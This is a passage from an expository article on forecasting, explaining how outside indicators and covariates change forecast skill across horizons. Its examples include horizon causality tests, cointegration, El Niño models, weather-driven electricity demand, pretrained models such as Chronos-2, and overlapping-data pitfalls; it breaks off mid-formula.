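Forecasts with and without the indicator both lose skill as the horizon grows, but the gap between them more than doubles from one month to three before it narrows. One month ahead, the current value of the indicator, x, has affected the target only once. By the third month it has affected the target three times, and more than a third of the first two effects remains. After that, x has decayed too far to add much. Skill stays at or above 5 percent for 7 months with history alone and for 12 months with the indicator.

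The gain peaks near the horizon

h = ln(ln φ / ln ρ) / ln(ρ/φ)

which is 3.2 months here. With more persistent series the peak comes much later. If φ and ρ are both 0.9, it comes at nine or ten months, and if φ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.98, at about 19. Someone who tested such an indicator only one month ahead could easily dismiss it.

The gain also depends on how much the target's history already reveals about the indicator. If the target had no shocks of its own (σₑ² = 0), its history would reveal last month's x exactly, so the indicator would add only the latest shock to x, and P would fall from 0.63 to 0.19. P also falls if the two shocks tend to have the same sign, because a surprise in y then helps to estimate the latest shock in x.

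### A fast indicator and a slow target

Swapping the persistences gives φ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, and setting σᵤ² = 0.75 keeps the variance of x at 1. Today's x still has the same effect on the target at every horizon, because the formula for g(h) is symmetric in φ and ρ. But the variance of the target rises from 2.21 to 8.73, and much more of it carries over from one month to the next.

| h (months) | Skill, history alone | Skill with the indicator | Cut in MSE |
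|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 15% |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1% |

History now provides nearly all of the skill because the target is so persistent that its latest value is already a good forecast. This skill doesn't come from revealing the indicator, since the history of y accounts for only 6 percent of the variance of x (P = 0.94). Adding the indicator to history never raises skill by more than about 0.06, and it moves the last horizon with at least 5 percent skill only from 14 months to 15.

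One month ahead, the indicator cuts the MSE by 19 percent, compared with 14 percent in the previous example, but it adds less than half as much skill (0.03 against 0.07) because the forecast from history alone already has little error. The fast indicator would rank above the slow one if a study reported only MSE ratios at h = 1, even though the slow one adds much more skill at every horizon in the table.

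### Useless next month, useful the month after

Granger's criterion concerns forecasts one period ahead. In the two-variable system, this is enough to establish whether an indicator is useful at all, because an indicator with β = 0 has g(h) = 0 at every horizon. Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, showed that it is not enough when the forecaster also has a third series. They generalised the criterion to causality at horizon h, meaning that the indicator's past improves the forecast h periods ahead when the forecaster already has all the other series.

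Suppose that cheaper mortgages lead builders to apply for more permits, and that more permits lead to more construction a month later. Let y be construction, z permits and x an index of how cheap mortgages are:

yₜ₊₁ = 0.5·yₜ + 0.5·zₜ + eₜ₊₁

zₜ₊₁ = 0.5·zₜ + 0.5·xₜ + vₜ₊₁

A forecaster who has y and z gains nothing from x when predicting construction next month, because x does not appear in the first equation. Two months ahead, substitution gives

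yₜ₊₂ = 0.25·yₜ + 0.5·zₜ + 0.25·xₜ + shocks

and the mortgage index now has a weight of 0.25. Today's mortgage costs affect next month's permits, which nobody has seen yet, and those permits affect construction the month after. If the forecaster doesn't have the permits series, the index helps one month ahead as well, because last month's mortgage costs are a clue to this month's permits. The horizon at which an indicator starts to help therefore depends on the other series in the model.

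An indicator can also help at one and three months but not at two. In the two-variable system, g(2) = β(φ + ρ), which is zero if ρ = −φ. This can happen when the indicator tends to swing back each month. With φ = 0.5, ρ = −0.5 and β = 0.5, g(h) is 0.5 at one month, zero at two and 0.125 at three.

A forecaster interested in a particular horizon therefore has to test the indicator at that horizon. *Short run and long run causality in time series* (Dufour, Pelletier and Renault, 2006) does this with direct regressions on current and past values of every series, testing whether all the coefficients on the indicator are zero. With the iterated method, the same hypothesis would be a complicated restriction on products of coefficients.

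The standard version of their test too often finds effects that don't exist in samples of ordinary size. They ran it on four series of random numbers, each 383 months long, with no predictive relationships. At the 5 percent level, it should have found an effect in about 5 percent of runs, but it found one in 27 percent at h = 1 and 64 percent at h = 12. They instead took critical values from simulated data in which the indicator has no effect, which lowered the false alarm rate to about 5 percent.

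They then applied the corrected test to monthly US data from 1965 to 1996 on real GDP, prices, the federal funds rate (the overnight interest rate the Federal Reserve steers) and nonborrowed reserves (bank reserves not borrowed from the Federal Reserve). Every series was in growth rates, and the model had 16 lags of each.

- The funds rate did not help predict GDP growth one or two months ahead. It helped from 3 to 20 months ahead, though only at the 10 percent significance level for horizons of 3 to 6 months and 19 to 20 months. The strongest results were at 8 to 13 months.
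- GDP growth helped predict the funds rate, but only from one to five months ahead.
- Reserves helped predict the funds rate one month ahead, but did not help predict GDP at any horizon up to 24 months. A chain from one series to another and on to a third does not guarantee a detectable effect at the end of it.

Dufour and colleagues found few effects at long horizons. They suggest this is because the coefficients in forecasts of stationary series shrink to zero as the horizon grows. That reason also applies to the two-variable system.

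The evidence for the funds rate is suggestive, but weaker than a run of 18 significant horizons makes it look. With 12 pairs of series and 24 horizons there were 288 tests, of which about 29 would be significant at the 10 percent level by chance, and 33 were. Notably, more than half of the 33 concern one pair at consecutive horizons, but neighbouring horizons share most of their data, so they do not confirm one another independently. The monthly GDP figures are also estimates built from quarterly data, which probably makes GDP's own past look more informative at one or two months than it would be for a real forecaster. Finally, the tests use the same data that was used to fit the model, so they do not show that the funds rate would have improved forecasts on new dates.

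A test of this kind gives a yes or no at each horizon. Dufour and Taamouti (2010), in *Short and long run causality measures*, measure the strength of the effect instead. They extend Geweke's measure to any horizon. It previously covered only h = 1, where it misses indirect effects like the one through building permits. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without the indicator to the error variance with it. For the slow indicator above, it is 0.15 at one month, 0.22 at three and 0.04 at twelve.

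### Series that trend together

Many economic series, such as short-term and long-term interest rates or consumption and income, wander like random walks but do not drift far from one another. Economists call such series cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them, such as the gap between them, keeps returning to its mean. *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that, on the usual accuracy measures, modelling cointegrated series jointly helps least at long horizons, even though the link between them has had more time to take effect.

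Their example has two series:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

Suppose the indicator x is a random walk with shocks ε, and y is x plus temporary noise v, where ε and v both have a variance of 1. A forecaster with both series predicts that y will equal today's x, and the mean squared error (MSE) at horizon h is h + 1. A forecaster with only the history of y has to estimate today's x from noisy readings. That estimate has an error variance of about 0.62, so the MSE is h + 1.62.

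The second series therefore reduces the MSE by 0.62 at every horizon. In the notation above, g(h) is always 1 and P is 0.62. But the error from future shocks to the random walk grows without limit, so the percentage reduction in MSE shrinks, from 24 percent one month ahead to 5 percent at a year and 1 percent at five years. Christoffersen and Diebold prove that the same happens in cointegrated systems generally. As the horizon grows, the ratio of the summed MSEs of the separate forecasts to those of the joint forecasts tends to 1.

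Christoffersen and Diebold argue that standard accuracy measures don't test whether forecasts fit together. Joint forecasts of two interest rates always imply a sensible long-run gap between them. Separate forecasts do so only on average, because each uses only its own series and ignores the current gap. In their example, the error in the predicted gap between y and x has a variance of 1 for the joint forecasts and 1.62 for the separate ones, at every horizon. They propose a score that adds the squared errors in the gap and in the monthly change in x. On that score the separate forecasts are 31 percent worse, whether the horizon is one month or fifty.

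The right score depends on what the forecast is for. A borrower who wants to know the level of long-term rates in five years gains almost nothing from joint modelling. But a bank that borrows at short-term rates and lends at long-term ones earns the difference between them, so the joint forecast is better for the bank at any horizon.

Earlier simulation studies seemed to show large gains from cointegration at long horizons. Christoffersen and Diebold attribute these gains to the choice of comparison model. Engle and Yoo (1987), for example, compared a cointegrated model with one fitted to the levels of the series, which did not require them to be random walks. In limited samples, a model fitted to levels tends to estimate that the series return to a mean, and the resulting errors grow with the horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold simulated samples of 100 observations and fitted the comparison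 model to changes instead. It then matched the cointegrated model at long horizons, even though it left out the link between the two series. The long-run gains in the earlier studies came from treating the series as random walks, which a history-only model can also do.

### Slow ocean states and El Niño

In El Niño forecasting, outside indicators have been measured to add most at longer horizons. El Niño is a warming of the surface of the tropical Pacific that recurs every two to seven years. Forecasters track it with the Niño 3.4 index, the sea-surface temperature in a central strip of the equatorial Pacific relative to normal for the time of year. One important indicator is the warm water volume, a measure of how deep the warm upper layer of the equatorial Pacific is. It changes six to nine months before the surface temperature does.

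*Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents XRO, a forecasting model that extends the two-variable system above to ten series. They are the Niño 3.4 index, the warm water volume, and eight indices of sea-surface temperature patterns elsewhere in the Pacific and in the Indian and Atlantic oceans. Each series depends on the current values of all ten. The coefficients vary over the year, and the model includes a few squared terms. A smaller version uses only the first two series.

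Zhao and colleagues fitted both versions to data from 1950 to 1999 and tested them on 2002 to 2022. They repeated the test on two earlier 21-year periods, fitting the models to the remaining data each time. The ten-series model was more accurate in all three periods. In the 2002–2022 test, it also beat the average of the operational physics-based models at leads of more than nine months. When it forecast 1979 to 2022, the same years it was fitted to, its correlation with the actual index was still above 0.5 at 18 months. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a forecast skill of at most 0.25. When Zhao and colleagues left three years at a time out of the fitting and forecast those years, the correlation stayed above 0.5 up to 17 months. *Precursors, Pathways, and State-Dependent Reliability of Long-range ENSO Prediction* (2026) reports a larger drop. Leaving out two years at a time lowered the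 model's correlation by about 0.10 for forecasts of December made 10 and 16 months earlier.

Panahi and Bracco (2026), in *LatENSO v1.0*, made a cleaner comparison by refitting several models to the same data and scoring them on the same 394 forecast dates between 1981 and 2022, in years left out of the fitting. The table gives the average correlation between the forecast and the actual index.

| What the forecast uses | 3 to 9 months ahead | 10 to 18 months ahead |
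|---|---|---|
| Latest value of the index | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Index and warm water volume | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus two other indices from the tropical Pacific | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Index, warm water volume and all eight other indices | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The first row is a no-change forecast, but an AR(1) would have the same correlation at each lead because it only shrinks the latest value towards the mean, which doesn't change the correlation. The warm water volume therefore adds 0.35 to the correlation of the simplest history-only forecasts at 3 to 9 months and 0.58 at 10 to 18 months. The other oceans add another 0.05 and 0.07. Panahi and Bracco also report skill against the long-run mean, which averages −0.61 for the no-change forecast, 0.42 for the two-series model and 0.47 for the ten-series model over leads of 1 to 18 months.

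History alone could provide some of the first step, because the index tends to swing from warm to cold and back, and a model with more lags could learn this pattern. In *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained one type of neural network separately on the index alone and on all ten series. In a test on 2002 to 2023, the index-only network kept a correlation above 0.5 only at short leads, while the ten-series network did so at leads of up to 13 months. The comparison probably understates the value of history, because the ten-series network also had the time of year as an input, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the index-only network overfitted.

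The evidence for the other oceans is weaker than for the warm water volume. The 394 forecasts start in only 36 years, and Panahi and Bracco estimate that the smallest difference in correlation such a sample can detect is about 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the pair of models. The gains of 0.05 and 0.07 fall within that range, so they may be too small to detect reliably. Accuracy also varies more between decades than between models. The ten-series model's average correlation over 1 to 18 months was 0.78 for 1981–1991 and 0.46 for 2002–2013.

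Zhao and colleagues tested whether the gain from the other oceans depends on persistence. They first set the starting values of the eight outside indices to normal, which removed most of the gain. They then restored those values but made the indices return to normal faster than they really do, on time scales from 5 to 360 days. As the indices became more persistent, accuracy rose step by step from that of the two-series model to that of the full one. In the two-variable system, this corresponds to raising ρ while keeping everything else the same.

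The other oceans seem to act partly through the warm water volume, much as mortgage costs act through building permits in the earlier example. When Zhang and colleagues removed the warm water volume from the ten series, long-lead accuracy fell sharply in both their network and XRO. It was also poor when they kept the warm water volume but removed the eight other indices. The other oceans' effects can take more than a year to appear. Zhao and colleagues estimate from their model that unusual Indian Ocean temperatures in autumn 1996 raised the Niño 3.4 index by about 0.4 °C some 15 months later, near the peak of the very strong 1997–98 El Niño.

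Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far ahead El Niño could be forecast. They made small changes to their network's starting conditions and found that the forecast errors grew for about 30 months before levelling off. This estimate describes their fitted model and may not hold for the real ocean. The forecasting models they reviewed lose useful accuracy after 15 to 20 months.

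## What if the indicator's own future is unknown?

The regressions in the previous section used only indicator values that were already known. Many models instead relate the target to the indicator in the same period, because today's cold weather raises today's electricity demand and today's discount raises today's sales. To forecast demand three days ahead with such a model, the forecaster needs the temperature three days ahead. If it isn't known yet, the forecaster has to use a forecast of it, and any errors in that forecast carry over into the demand forecast.

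### Ashley's condition

The simplest model of this kind is

yₜ = α + β·xₜ + eₜ

where e is a shock unrelated to x. Let x̂ₜ₊ₕ be a forecast of the indicator h periods ahead. The forecast of the target is then α + β·x̂ₜ₊ₕ, and its error is

β(xₜ₊ₕ − x̂ₜ₊ₕ) + eₜ₊ₕ

The two parts are unrelated, so the MSE of the target's forecast is

β²·MSE(x̂) + σₑ²

The second term is the same at every horizon. The first grows with h, because the indicator becomes harder to forecast. A forecaster who ignores x and predicts the mean of y has an MSE of β²·Var(x) + σₑ². Using x̂ is therefore better only if

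MSE(x̂) < Var(x)

Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, showed for a variety of models that adding an indicator makes the forecasts worse whenever the indicator's own forecast fails this condition.

Dividing by the variance of y expresses the result as skill. The target's skill at horizon h is the share of its variance that x would explain if x were known, multiplied by the skill of the forecast of x. If temperature explains 64 percent of the variation in demand and the temperature forecast has a skill of 0.5, the demand forecast has a skill of 0.32. Ashley's condition is therefore that h is still within the indicator's own content horizon.

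Forecasts of macroeconomic indicators are often too inaccurate to help predict another series. Ashley tested forecasts from a variety of sources and found that, with a few exceptions, their mean squared error commonly exceeded the variance of the variable more than a quarter or two ahead. In one example, commercial forecasts of the indicator were so inaccurate that a model using only the target's own past looked preferable. Consistent with this, estimates made decades later put the content horizon for GDP growth at about one or two quarters. A company that models its sales using GDP growth can therefore fit past sales very well and still gain nothing from the model a year ahead.

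A forecaster who checks the condition has to estimate both the MSE and the variance, often from a few dozen past forecasts. A measured MSE slightly below the variance is then weak evidence that the forecast is useful. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) proposes three formal procedures, one using the ratio of the two, one using their difference and one Bayesian.

### Electricity demand and the weather

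Temperature is an indicator with good outside forecasts, at least for a few days ahead. Suppose that in winter each degree below the normal temperature for the date raises electricity demand by 1 percent. Temperature varies around normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and everything else that affects demand has a standard deviation of 3 percent. The variance of demand is then 16 + 9 = 25. With a weather forecast whose root mean squared error is 2 °C, the MSE for demand is 4 + 9 = 13, and the skill is 1 − 13/25 = 0.48.

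The table extends this example to two weeks. The weather errors are invented, but they grow roughly as one would expect. The last two columns assume that temperature follows a daily AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.7 and that the other influences on demand are white noise.

| Days ahead | Weather forecast's typical error | Skill if temperature were known | Skill with the weather forecast | Skill with today's temperature only | Skill with demand's own history only |
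|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 °C | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2 °C | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 3 °C | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 4 °C | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 5 °C | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weather forecast helps most three to seven days ahead, when today's temperature is no longer much help but meteorologists still have some skill. At ten days, the forecast's MSE equals the variance of temperature, so using it is no better than assuming normal weather, and at 14 days it is worse.

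Meeting Ashley's condition does not guarantee a gain over lagged history, because the target's past contains some information about the indicator. In this example, demand's own history predicts tomorrow's temperature with a typical error of about 3.2 °C. A weather service with an error of 3.5 °C would meet the condition, being below the 4 °C limit, but using its forecasts would predict tomorrow's demand less accurately than using history alone.

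A forecast that fails the condition can still contain useful information. Ashley suggested that the poor results arose either because the macroeconomic forecasts were no better than the sample mean or because putting them directly into the model in place of x was the wrong way to use them. If the ten-day weather forecast varies as much as the weather itself, an error of 4 °C implies a correlation of 0.5 with the actual temperature. Halving every predicted departure from normal then raises the skill of the temperature forecast from 0 to 0.25 and the skill for demand from 0 to 0.16. At 14 days the correlation is about 0.22, and multiplying the predicted departures by that factor raises the skill for demand from −0.36 to 0.03.

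The forecaster can find the right amount of shrinkage by regressing demand on the weather forecasts issued h days earlier, instead of on the temperatures that followed. This is a direct regression with the old forecast as a past-only indicator. It requires an archive of past forecasts for each horizon, but many forecasters have only the actual temperatures.

Ignoring errors in the indicator's forecast also makes the main forecast look more certain than it is. A model fitted to actual temperatures has errors with a standard deviation of 3 percent, which suggests a 95 percent interval of about ±5.9 percent. Three days ahead, the true standard deviation is √13 ≈ 3.6 percent, so that interval covers only about 90 percent of outcomes. At ten days it covers about 76 percent. *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* (2000) describes this as the main reason the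 standard formula gives intervals that are too narrow.

### Planned promotions, holidays and prices

For a known-ahead variable, MSE(x̂) is zero at every horizon, so the variable contributes as much to a distant forecast as to a near one. For example, a shop might sell an average of 100 units of a product on an ordinary day and 150 on a promotion day. Promotions fall on a random fifth of days, and other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 10 units. Promotions then contribute 400 to the variance of sales, and everything else contributes 100. A forecast that uses the promotion calendar has a skill of 0.80 both for tomorrow and for a day six months away. Without the calendar, past sales and past promotions have no predictive value, because the timing of promotions is random.

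The gain is smaller when the calendar is regular. If the shop ran a promotion every fifth day, a model with enough lags would learn the pattern from past sales. Similarly, the seasonal pattern in a sales history includes most of the effect of Christmas, but a yearly lag can miss Easter because its date changes from year to year.

Variables known in advance have limits too. A shop knows its own planned prices but not its competitors', and plans can change. The history must also contain enough examples of an event for a model to forecast its effect with confidence. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, gave their pretrained model several promotion schedules for the same retail series. The sales forecast settled at its baseline with no promotions planned and rose with many. When they entered a permanent promotion, which had never occurred in the history, the model predicted high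 sales with a much wider range.

They also show how calendar information helps when a shop closes for a long period. Given only past sales, the model had no information about why sales had dropped to zero, and its forecast became very uncertain. When it was also given a variable marking the days the shop was open, its forecast range stayed narrow during the closure and it predicted that sales would resume when the shop reopened.

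The number of customers entering a shop moves with sales on the same day, but nobody knows next month's number. Ansari and colleagues forecast sales under three scenarios, with the customer count steady, 20 percent higher and 20 percent lower, and the sales forecasts rose and fell with the count. These forecasts are conditional, since each estimates what sales would be if a given number of customers came. An unconditional sales forecast also needs a forecast of the customer count, and Ashley's condition then applies.

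### Past-only indicators

Without an outside forecast or a plan, the forecaster has to predict the indicator from data already available. If x follows an AR(1) with coefficient ρ and a mean of zero, its best forecast is ρʰ·xₜ, and the forecast of the target becomes

α + β·ρʰ·xₜ

When the indicator's future is unknown, the forecast amounts to a regression of yₜ₊ₕ on today's x. Forecasting the indicator first adds no information, even with an elaborate model, and the indicator's contribution to skill is multiplied by ρ² with each period ahead. An economic indicator that explains 64 percent of the target in the same month, and has ρ = 0.9, gives a skill of 0.52 one month ahead, 0.34 at three months and 0.05 at twelve. These figures are for the indicator alone, so its gain over the target's own history is smaller. Only an indicator that leads the target, such as the upstream river gauge, delays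 this decay.

Because the forecaster has to estimate ρ, the indicator has a content horizon like any other series, and beyond that horizon the extra equation makes the forecast worse.

### Tests that use the true future values

Economists distinguish an ex ante forecast, which uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, from an ex post forecast, which uses the indicator's actual future values. *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, a chapter in a book on econometric models, describes the ex post setting as unrealistic but useful because it isolates the model's own error. In the electricity example, an ex post test would give a skill of 0.64 at every horizon, including 14 days, where the ex ante forecast is worse than predicting the mean.

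The difference can be large in practice. Ansari and colleagues used Chronos-2 to predict river flow in 1,582 German catchments over the year 2000 from earlier data on flow, rain, temperature and sunlight. With past flow alone, the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a hydrology score nearly the same as R²(h), was 0.15. It rose to 0.68 when they also entered the actual weather for 2000. An existing set of neural networks trained on these rivers scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched that score after further training on the same data.

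Ansari and colleagues correctly call this task "simulation". The gain from 0.15 to 0.68 measures how well the model infers the effect of rain on rivers. A forecaster in December 1999 would have had useful rain forecasts for perhaps a week or two, and after that the model's skill would have fallen back towards that of a forecast from past flow alone.

### What pretrained models gain from covariates

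Machine-learning researchers call outside indicators covariates, and many pretrained forecasting models cannot use them. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretrained models in *Chronos-2*. Three of them (Chronos-2, COSMIC and Moirai-1.0) accepted both past-only and known-ahead covariates. TabPFN-TS accepted only known-ahead covariates, and Toto-1.0 accepted only past-only ones. The other five, including Moirai-2.0, used only the target's history.

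Chronos-2 cuts each series into blocks of 16 periods. Its layers alternate between combining information over time within one series and combining information across the target and its covariates within the same block. The user supplies the future values of known-ahead covariates, and the model treats the future values of past-only covariates as missing. TabPFN-TS adapts a model trained on millions of artificial regression tables. Each row is a period, with columns for the time and the covariates, and the model predicts the target for the future rows. Both models infer the relation between the target and the covariates from the history the user supplies, so neither needs fitting to the new data.

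Shchur and colleagues measured the value of covariates on the 42 tasks in *fev-bench* that have covariates changing over time. On the 35 tasks with more than one target, they also tested whether forecasting the targets jointly beats forecasting them separately. The skill scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast and use an error measure that also accounts for the predicted range. The last column shows the gain as a reduction in average error.

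| Test | Model | Skill without | Skill with | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding covariates (42 tasks) | Chronos-2 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| Adding covariates (42 tasks) | TabPFN-TS | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| Forecasting targets jointly (35 tasks) | Chronos-2 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1% |
| Forecasting targets jointly (35 tasks) | Toto-1.0 | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1% |

According to the task lists, 30 of the 42 tasks have known-ahead covariates, and 12 of those also have past-only ones. The other 12 have only past-only covariates. Most tasks come from retail (17) or energy (16), where plans and weather matter most. Only three concern the economy, and all three have past-only covariates. The average gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a sentiment index or an activity measure would improve a macroeconomic forecast.

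Shchur and colleagues gave TabPFN-TS only the covariates known in advance, so it had no extra information on the 12 past-only tasks. If those tasks contributed no gain, the 13 percent average means error fell by about 17 percent on the other 30.

The benchmark cannot show how the gain changes with the horizon. Each task has one fixed horizon, such as 24 hours for electricity prices, 28 days for daily store sales or 12 months for US macroeconomic data, and the score averages the errors over all the steps up to it. Shchur and colleagues chose a wider variety of data over repeating a dataset at several horizons.

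Some of the variables marked as known would not be known to a real forecaster. One task is to predict daily air pollution in an Italian city 28 days ahead, with three weather variables marked as known for all 28 days. The European electricity-demand tasks run up to seven days ahead and take their weather data from Renewables.ninja, which draws on reconstructions of past weather. Shchur and colleagues do not specify whether the future values are observations or archived forecasts. If they are observations, these tasks are ex post tests and overstate how much covariates would help in practice, probably most at the end of the forecast period.

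Ansari and colleagues (2026) compared Chronos-2's forecasts of one electricity-demand series with and without weather data. Adding past values of air temperature, dew point and pressure to demand's own history reduced the error, and adding their future values as well gave the most accurate forecast. One would expect this order from the electricity table above, but a single series is only an illustration.

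### Why joint forecasts add so little

When a model forecasts several targets together, none of their futures is known, so each is at best a past-only indicator for the others. The gain of about 1 percent is what you would expect if most of these series lead one another only slightly.

In their 2025 report, Ansari and colleagues suggest another reason. Takens's theorem, a result about dynamical systems, implies that past values of one variable can often be enough to reconstruct the behaviour of the whole system. A long history of one series may therefore contain most of the information the others would add. In the two-variable system of the previous section, this corresponds to a small P, meaning that the target's past already reveals most of the indicator.

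Joint forecasting helps in some settings. Ansari and colleagues (2026) forecast respiratory illness incidence in 31 European countries and found that forecasting the countries together worked better than forecasting each from its own history. Epidemics can reach some countries before others, so data from the countries hit early could help forecast incidence in the later ones.

Chronos-2 learned relations between series entirely from artificial data. Its skill score on *fev-bench* was 46.9 percent when its developers trained it on all of these data, 44.9 percent without the examples in which one series affects another at the same moment, and 45.9 percent without the examples of delayed effects. This suggests that relations within the same period matter more on this benchmark than delayed ones, which the developers attribute to its many tasks with covariates whose future values are known. They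 also say the model works best with leads of up to about 30 periods, so a daily indicator with a lead of three months would need further training or conversion to weekly data.

### A controlled test of simple relations

A benchmark score combines two abilities, extrapolating the target's history and working out how the covariates affect it. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, separated them by computing targets from the covariates with simple formulas, with the covariates known over the whole forecast period. In the easiest test, the covariate was a copy of the target, so the correct forecast was to repeat it. In another, the target was the square root of road traffic plus electricity use minus the square of solar output.

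The table shows their results for forecasting one day of hourly data from one week of history. The MSE is relative to the variance of the history, so 0 is perfect and 1 is very poor.

| Target | Chronos-2, history only | Chronos-2, with covariates | TabPFN-TS, history only | TabPFN-TS, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, with a copy | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.042 |
| Solar output, with a copy | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
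| Road traffic, with a copy | 0.193 | 0.056 | 0.401 | 0.003 |
| Square-root formula | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.001 |

Chronos-2 forecast better from history alone, but TabPFN-TS made better use of the covariates. On the square-root formula, Chronos-2's forecasts did not improve even with covariates that fully determined the answer. Both models did badly with only 24 hours of history, even when given a copy of the target. On road traffic, for example, the error remained above 1.

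Which model did better also depended on the horizon. When the target was the sum of two artificial random walks and the models had 168 past values, TabPFN-TS had an error 47 percent lower than Chronos-2's over 24 steps. Over 96 steps its error was 79 percent higher, and over 672 steps it was 3.6 times as high. Both models' errors grew with the horizon even though the covariates' future was known. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that TabPFN-TS does well at short horizons because the future values there resemble the past ones. A random walk eventually leaves the range it covered in the history, and the model then has to extrapolate. Knowing the indicator's future therefore removes the error in forecasting the indicator, but not the error in estimating its relation to the target. An ordinary linear regression would have had neither error in this test, because the target was an exact sum that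 could be recovered from a few past values.

Berthelier and colleagues also made the target in one formula depend on its own previous value, and raised the coefficient on that value from 0 to 0.8. As the coefficient rose, the advantage of TabPFN-TS shrank and Chronos-2 increasingly outperformed it. This was partly because TabPFN-TS received only the covariates in these artificial tests, without any time variables, so it could do little to follow the target's own dynamics.

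This helps reconcile the controlled test with *fev-bench*, where TabPFN-TS gained more from covariates than Chronos-2 did (8.4 points against 6.1) but still finished behind it. Most real targets are persistent, so a model that extrapolates their history well has an advantage that better use of covariates may not overcome. The ranking could reverse for a target that depends almost entirely on known-ahead variables, such as sales driven by an irregular promotion calendar.

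## Why are long-horizon gains easy to overstate?

The formulas for an indicator's gain leave out the error from estimating its coefficients. The estimates are least reliable at long horizons, where even decades of data contain few separate outcomes. The usual measures of fit don't reveal this problem, and they often improve as the horizon grows even when nothing is predictable.

### The cost of an extra coefficient

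Suppose the target depends on an indicator x with a mean of zero, and that σ² is the variance of everything x doesn't explain. The forecaster uses an estimate β̂ in place of the true β, so the forecast misses by an extra (β̂ − β)·x. With T observations, Breitung and Knüppel give the variance of the estimate as σ²/(T·σₓ²), where σₓ² is the variance of x. Multiplying by the average value of x², which is also σₓ², leaves

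σ²/T

Each estimated coefficient therefore adds about σ²/T to the expected MSE, whether or not the indicator helps. With 120 observations, this adds about 0.8 percent of σ². An indicator that truly cuts the error variance by 0.5 percent would then raise the MSE by about 0.3 percent, so the forecasts would be better without it.

Estimating coefficients for k indicators adds about k times as much expected squared forecast error as estimating one, and somewhat more when k is a sizeable fraction of T, the number of observations used for estimation. If the indicators are normally distributed, adding them leaves the expected squared forecast error unchanged when they truly explain a share k/(T − 2) of the variance that the simpler model leaves unexplained.

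| Observations | Break-even share, 1 indicator | Break-even share, 20 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 120 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 480 | 0.2% | 4% |

Twenty indicators that together explain 10 percent of the remaining variance would make forecasts about 8 percent worse with 120 observations and 6 percent better with 480. The fit to past data does not reveal this, because even twenty columns of random numbers would explain about 17 percent of the variance in a sample of 120. Diffusion-index models avoid much of this loss of accuracy by compressing hundreds of series into a few factors.

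### Ten years of data, ten outcomes

The σ²/T rule assumes that each observation adds new information, which is rarely true of long-horizon data. Economists often forecast the total change over the next 12 months, and ten years of monthly data contain 109 such totals. But each total shares 11 of its 12 months with the next one, and at most ten of them cover separate periods.

How much this matters depends on the persistence of the indicator. If the monthly changes are pure noise, two totals that start j months apart have a correlation of 1 − j/12. For an indicator that follows an AR(1) with coefficient ρ, the overlap multiplies the cost of its coefficient by

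1 + 2·[ρ(1 − 1/12) + ρ²(1 − 2/12) + … + ρ¹¹(1 − 11/12)]

| Persistence of the indicator, ρ | Cost of its coefficient, as a share of σ² | Equivalent number of separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 0.9 | 7.6% | 13 |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 0.98 | 10.2% | 10 |

An indicator that changes a lot from month to month gives the regression 109 different starting points. A slow indicator has nearly the same value for many months in a row, paired with nearly the same outcome, so it provides much less independent evidence. Only slow indicators can help at long horizons, so this problem is worst for the indicators with the largest possible gains.

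With ρ = 0.95, using all 109 rows instead of the ten separate years adds the equivalent of about one observation. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018) likewise conclude in *Long-Horizon Predictability* that overlapping returns bring only a marginal benefit. Software that treats the rows as independent will report a standard error about three times too small, so a t-statistic of 3 should be about 1. Researchers usually correct for the overlap, but Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson found that even the corrected t-statistics were greatly overstated.

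Out-of-sample tests of long-horizon forecasts also cover few separate periods. A test that makes a 24-month forecast every month for 38 years produces over 400 forecast errors, but 38 years contain only 19 non-overlapping two-year periods.

### R² can rise with the horizon when nothing is predictable

In finance, the strongest evidence that stock returns are predictable came from long horizons. Researchers regressed returns over one to five years on the dividend yield (dividends divided by share prices) and found that R² grew steadily with the horizon. Many took this to mean that short-run noise averages out, making the effect of the dividend yield easier to see.

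Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2008) gave another explanation in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*. The dividend yield is very persistent, with a correlation of 0.953 from one year to the next. Suppose it has no predictive value, but an unusually good year for shares happens to follow a high yield. That year appears in one of the one-year returns and in five of the overlapping five-year returns. Because the yield was also high in the surrounding years, all five pair a high yield with a high return, and the five-year regression counts the same coincidence about five times.

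Let β₁ be the slope that chance produces at one year. The expected slope at J years is then

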